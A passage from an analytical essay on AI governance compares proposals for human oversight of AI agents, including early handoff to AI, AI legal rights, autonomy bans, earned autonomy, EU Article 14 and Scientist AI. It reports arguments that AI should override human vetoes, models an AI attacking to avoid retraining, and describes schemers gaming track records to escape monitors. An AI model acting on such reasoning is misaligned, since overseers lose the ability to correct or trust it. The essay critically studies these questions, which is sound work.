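*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) goes much further, arguing that AI systems should eventually make most of the important decisions. It is a personal essay that the pseudonymous blogger wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. The main argument is that AI systems could become more virtuous and intelligent than people, and could decide faster in a crisis. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that these systems should be willing to revise their values after careful thought. Most past societies did things that now seem terrible, so a system that permanently adopted today's values would probably preserve some serious mistakes.

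The essay sets strict conditions for handing control to AI systems. There should be strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, and they should be highly intelligent, skilled at philosophy, stable in their preferences and willing to change their minds for good reasons. They should also first prove themselves on less important decisions, such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a human veto would then do more harm than good, like letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

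The comparison overlooks that anyone can see who won a chess game, while there is no agreed way to tell who is right about a moral question. For example, one world might have 1,000 people with a welfare of 1 each, and another 100 people with a welfare of 5 each. The first world is better under a theory that adds up welfare, by 1,000 to 500. The second is better under a theory that first subtracts a critical level of 2 from each person's welfare, by 300 to −1,000. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking philosophers whether AI systems are better at philosophy than the best humans. Philosophers could judge the quality of the arguments, but they disagree about which theory is correct.

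This kind of handoff requires more of alignment than any other proposal here. Developers usually test alignment by comparing what a system does with what people intend. A system that has discovered a moral truth and one whose values have gone wrong would both depart from those intentions, so developers can't use disagreement alone to tell them apart.

The argument for an early handoff to AI systems also conflicts with corrigibility. Bentham's Bulldog would like the handoff to be reversible, through a legal process that lets people take back control. But people would be most likely to use that process when they strongly disagreed with the AI systems, which is when Bentham's Bulldog expects the systems to be right. If the systems accepted the decision, people would have the veto that Bentham's Bulldog rejects, and if the systems refused, the handoff would be permanent.

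Another objection is that handoff would take away people's right to govern themselves. Bentham's Bulldog replies that conscious AI systems might one day vastly outnumber people, and that excluding them from decisions would be a greater wrong. This depends on whether AI systems can be conscious, which nobody knows. People could also keep control of the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of space. That would leave people in charge of what most of them care about, but only if the AI systems kept to the agreement after people had lost the power to enforce it.

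### Legal rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems whose aims differ from ours the rights to own property, make contracts and sue. If people can shut down or retrain such a system whenever they like, it has a reason to attack first, and people who know this have a reason to shut it down early. Salib and Goldstein argue that these rights would give both sides something to lose from a conflict.

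Suppose an AI system values winning a conflict at 100 and losing one at 0, and thinks it has a 20% chance of winning. Fighting then has an expected value of 20. The system does better to fight if peace is worth only 5 to it because it expects people to retrain it soon. But if rights let it earn and keep enough to make peace worth 30, it does better to trade.

This requires much less alignment, because the AI system only has to understand its own interests and expect people to keep their promises. It doesn't have to share people's values or care about the law for its own sake. Rights to trade are compatible with some forms of correction, but they are worth less to the system the more freely people can retrain it or take its property.

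The bargain gets weaker as AI systems become more powerful. If the system's chance of winning rises to 60%, fighting is worth 60 to it, which is more than the 30 it would get from peace. People may also have less to offer in trade as AI systems learn to do human work more cheaply. Property rights could speed up gradual disempowerment, because AI systems could use what they earned to buy land and energy or to lobby governments. Taxes and limits on what AI systems may own could slow this, but they would also make peace less valuable to those systems.

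## How the main proposals divide work between people and AI

People can't check everything AI systems do, so any plan for using them needs a rule about which tasks may go unchecked. A company can let an AI reviewer decide, or hand over almost all the work at once. Other proposals limit AI agents' autonomy, let agents earn it, require human oversight by law, or call for AI systems that advise people but never act.

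### A ban on fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would ban agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits people set in advance. They would let less autonomous agents do some work unchecked, as long as people kept some control. Mitchell and Ghosh later co-wrote the argument that oversight degrades the overseer.

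Mitchell and colleagues sort AI systems into five levels. At the first level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between fixed paths. At the third, it chooses how to use a tool, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it creates and runs new code. They argue that the risk to people rises with each level.

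The paper's best argument is about the fifth level, at which an agent can write and run any code. At the first four, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can stop it from contacting outsiders, for example. A fifth-level agent might find a way around that block or any other safeguard that exists only as software. The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment, has since made this danger more concrete.

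The claim that risk rises at every level has much weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news stories. They sorted these under 14 values, such as privacy and efficiency, and judged how autonomy affects each one. They concluded that more autonomy raises risk for nine of the values, and raises both risk and benefit for the other five. They did not measure how often anything went wrong at any level.

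The claim also follows partly from the paper's definitions. A system's level depends on how much control people give up, and many of the risks are of things happening outside human control, so those risks must rise with the level. Whether total harm rises depends on how well people would have used that control. Waymo's cars and the F-16's Auto-GCAS took control away from people and made them safer, although both do narrow jobs. In the paper's historical example, from 1980, computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people found the error by comparing warning systems. The example is a good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but we can learn little from it about coding agents.

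Researchers could test the claim by running one model on the same tasks at several levels of autonomy and comparing the harm. The closest evidence so far is from Zhang and colleagues, who found only a correlation between asking the user and overstepping less often.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) also argues against full autonomy. It lists 15 pieces of evidence of misaligned values and other risks in AI systems. These show that such problems occur, but not that they grow with each level of autonomy. The paper cites Mitchell and colleagues for that claim, so it isn't independent support.

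The two papers also define full autonomy differently, so the scope of a ban would depend on which definition it used. Adewumi and colleagues define a fully autonomous system as one that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. A ban based on that definition would allow a coding agent that fixes the bug it was told to fix, even if nothing limited the code it could run.

Mitchell and colleagues' definition is inconsistent with their list of levels. The list puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top level, which would include ordinary coding agents. The definition covers only agents that do this "beyond predefined constraints", so it would allow a coding agent in a sandbox. A ban based on the list would cover some of the most widely used agents. The definition is more practical, but it protects people only if the sandbox works, and it doesn't specify how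 much people should check what the agent does inside it.

### Autonomy earned by record

A company could give an agent more freedom as it proves reliable, rather than setting a permanent limit on its autonomy. In May 2026, Singapore convened experts from AI companies, governments and universities, who included this idea in ten principles for managing agents. Under these principles, people make decisions at fixed points, which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. A company can then relax its approval rules for agents that have performed well.

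Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, work out such a system in more detail:

- **Small tasks** that are short, predictable and unimportant skip the system altogether, because managing them would cost more than they are worth.
- **Routine tasks** that are easy to reverse need only a standing permission, which an agent can get through a good enough reputation.
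- **High-stakes tasks** need a new permission each time. It expires when the task ends, and may require a person's approval.
- **Failures** can cost an agent its permissions at once. If a reversible task fails, the system can give it to another agent, but if an important, irreversible one fails, the system must stop or call a person.

Under these rules, a new coding agent would ask before deleting any folder. After months of good work, it could delete folders that have backups, but a person would still have to approve any permanent deletion of customer records. The best argument for this approach is that it directs human attention to the actions where a check prevents the most harm. The approach also lets a company correct its mistakes by taking autonomy back.

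The weakest point is the assumption that an agent's record predicts how it will behave when the stakes are higher. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing the single score with separate credentials for each skill, and judging agents on their methods as well as their results. This would stop an agent from using a record in translation to get access to a bank account. It helps less with rare, high-stakes tasks, because few agents will have done enough of them to have a record.

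A good track record helps rule out careless agents but not deceptive ones. Suppose a company tests 100 agents. Sixty are reliable, 30 are careless and fail 1% of easy tasks, and 10 are schemers that do every easy task perfectly while they wait for an important one. The company promotes every agent that completes 300 easy tasks without a failure. Only one or two of the careless agents will pass, but all 10 schemers will, so the share of schemers rises from 10% of the agents tested to about 14% of those promoted.

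The Singapore principles are designed for agents that malfunction or are misused or compromised. The experts say the principles don't address agents that work as built but pursue misaligned goals. Tomašev and colleagues say most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they cite experiments in which models behaved differently when they detected that they were being tested.

An agent's record is only as accurate as the checks behind it, even if the agent is honest. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers notice the same share of an agent's failures, an agent that fails 1% of its tasks will have a recorded failure rate of about 0.14%. If the company then relaxes its checks, reviewers will notice fewer failures and the record will seem to improve. To avoid this, the company could keep inspecting a random sample of each agent's work, however good its record.

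Earned autonomy therefore suits frequent, reversible tasks, where failures soon show up and do limited damage. A good record on easier work supports letting an agent propose rare, irreversible actions, but it is a weak reason to let the agent take them alone.

### Human oversight required by law

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

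The article doesn't require a person to approve each decision. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and how people use it. For some biometric systems that identify people, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Council of the EU's June 2026 statement, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. According to the National Law Review, the change took effect on 27 July. Stand-alone systems include those used in hiring, education, credit decisions, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

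Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, so many agents may never fall under it. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas. They describe a Claude agent that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal with considerable autonomy, lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Selling snacks is not one of the eight areas. A coding agent that deletes a company's customer records could also fall outside the article. The law classifies systems mainly by their intended use, but an agent's danger also depends on its tools and permissions.

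The best argument for a legal duty is that it binds every company in the market, which reduces the competitive pressure to drop human checks. The duty also makes it more likely that people affected by a decision will have someone with the authority to reverse it.

However, a law that requires a person to oversee an algorithm does not ensure that the person can do so effectively. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are unable to do the oversight expected of them. The policies can then make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. They create a false sense of security and let agencies and software vendors shift the blame to the system's operator.

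Suppose staff at a benefits agency wrongly refuse 1,000 people a year, and an algorithm would wrongly refuse 2,000. The agency should reject the algorithm. If it adds caseworkers who correct 20% of the algorithm's mistakes, 1,600 people a year are still wrongly refused, 600 more than staff would refuse alone. But the agency may now use the algorithm because it can say that a person reviewed every refusal. In that case the human check leaves the public worse off, even though it reduces the algorithm's errors, because the agency would not have used the algorithm without it.

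Article 14 mentions automation bias, which is part of this problem, but knowing about a bias doesn't remove it, just as experience doesn't stop radiologists from missing rare targets. Requiring two people to check still leaves most errors uncaught if both are weak checkers. If each independently caught 13.6% of errors, together they would catch about 25%.

Green proposes that institutions, rather than individual operators, carry the main responsibility. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. In the benefits example, the agency would have to measure how many mistakes its caseworkers catch, so the figure of 1,600 would be known before anyone lost money.

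This is a better rule than requiring a person in every case, because Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person improves some decisions and worsens others. But an agency can measure everyday errors much more easily than rare disasters, so a trial with good results could still give false reassurance. Public review also takes expertise, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that governments already struggle to provide enough of it to govern AI agents.

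### AI that advises or guards but does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, 2025) proposes building powerful AI systems that aren't agents. The design, called *Scientist AI*, would try to explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own. People could use it for research, including research on AI safety. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI system's proposed action would do harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

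Scientist AI has two main parts. One produces theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The design is meant to take account of every plausible theory, not just the most likely one. For example, it might give a 98% probability to the theory that a folder holds temporary files, and 2% to the theory that it holds the only copy of last year's customer records. A system that acted on its best guess would allow the folder's deletion. Scientist AI would report a 2% chance of a serious loss and block the deletion, because that chance is far above the 1 in 3,000 at which checking the folder becomes worthwhile.

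The best argument for this proposal is that it tries to remove the cause of scheming, while most control methods try to contain an AI that schemes. A system without goals has no reason to deceive people, resist shutdown or cooperate with the agents it is guarding. If the design works, people could leave its calculations unchecked and concentrate on deciding how to use its answers.

It is uncertain whether this will work, because the 2025 paper is a research plan and doesn't test a finished system. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. Its researchers will have to show that training a very capable predictor doesn't also produce hidden goals, and that the predictor's probabilities stay accurate in situations unlike its training data. Like any AI reviewer, the guardrail would also have to leave unclear requests to the user.

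Someone could also easily turn such a system into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then carries out that action. The system's developers would have to control who could use it and for what, so safety would again depend partly on people and institutions.

Another objection is that people who follow advice without reading it have effectively let the adviser act. Suppose people follow 90% of a system's advice unread and catch 60% of the harmful advice they do read. Of every 100 harmful recommendations, they will carry out 94. An agent with no human check would carry out all 100, so the human decision prevents only six.

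Supporters can reply that harmful advice should be much rarer from a system that isn't trying to harm anyone. An honest system's mistakes wouldn't be timed to do the most damage, as a scheming system's bad advice would be. This is a good reply to worries about active loss of control, provided the system really has no goals. It doesn't address passive loss of control, because a government that followed honest advice on every question could still lose the ability to govern without it.

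### How the proposals compare

The table adds AI reviewers and early handoff.

| Proposal | Risk lowered | Risk raised | Human check kept | Control methods relied on | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on full autonomy | Agents getting around their limits | Exogenous risk, if reckless rivals ignore the ban | People set the limits and can override the agent | Sandboxes and restricted permissions | Weak for risk rising at every level; better for agents with unlimited code |
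| Earned autonomy | Routine failures, and attention wasted on safe tasks | Rare disasters caused by agents with good records | Approval of high-stakes and irreversible actions | Limited permissions, monitoring and automatic withdrawal of access | Plausible for common tasks; weak for rare ones |
| Oversight required by law | Decisions that nobody has the power to reverse | False security, and blame shifted to operators | Override and stop button; two people for some biometric matches | Monitoring and safe shutdown | Good evidence that people often check badly; little that the duty fixes this |
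| Scientist AI | Scheming | Over-reliance on advice | People decide whether to follow the advice | An AI guardrail on other systems' actions | Mostly theory |
| AI reviewers | Obvious dangers that people approve by mistake | Blind spots shared with the agent | Actions the user reserves, and some that the reviewer blocks | The reviewer, sandboxes and backups | Strong for obvious dangers; weak for unclear requests and scheming |
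| Early handoff | Exogenous risk | Takeover by schemers, or failure through poor judgement | Tests beforehand, and long-term decisions | Control during preparation; AI systems watching one another later | Theory and rough estimates |

### Which proposals can be combined

Earned autonomy and AI reviewers are the easiest proposals to combine. The AI reviewer can check routine actions, while the agent's record and the stakes determine which actions a person must also check. The record should also include results from random inspections by people, because the AI reviewer may share the agent's blind spots.

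Scientist AI could serve as a second AI reviewer. Suppose an ordinary reviewer misses 11% of dangerous actions and a Scientist AI guardrail misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 2.2% of dangerous actions will get past both. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.21, the average that Hossain and colleagues found among AI judges, about 4.8% will. The guardrail helps in either case, but it helps more if its unusual design leads it to make different mistakes from the ordinary reviewer.

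AI reviewers can help a company meet its duties under Article 14, but they can't replace the people the article requires. Earned autonomy is compatible with the article, which ties the amount of oversight to the risk. However, a company couldn't remove human oversight from a high-risk system altogether, however well the system performed. Green's proposal would strengthen any of these combinations by requiring the company or agency to show that its checks work before relying on them.

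A ban on full autonomy can work alongside earned autonomy if agents can earn only limited autonomy. Tomašev and colleagues consider fully autonomous agents only where suitable safety mechanisms exist, and add that people may never choose to trust such agents with moral decisions. The ban also fits well with Scientist AI, which could provide some of the benefits of advanced AI without an agent that acts beyond its limits.

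Full handoff is the hardest proposal to combine with the others. It is incompatible with a ban because AI systems would build their successors and choose a strategy without people setting limits in advance. It also conflicts with earned autonomy because a company racing a dangerous rival has no time to build a long record on comparable work. Redwood Research suggests testing a model's judgement in other fields, such as string theory, to try to create a substitute for that record quickly.

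A partial handoff leaves more room for compromise. AI systems could do safety research inside a sandbox, with AI reviewers checking their actions and people deciding which results to use. This would comply with the narrow version of the ban and might speed up much of the research. But if people had to understand every result before using it, their reading speed would again limit the work. If they stopped trying to understand the results, the company would be close to the full handoff it had meant to avoid.
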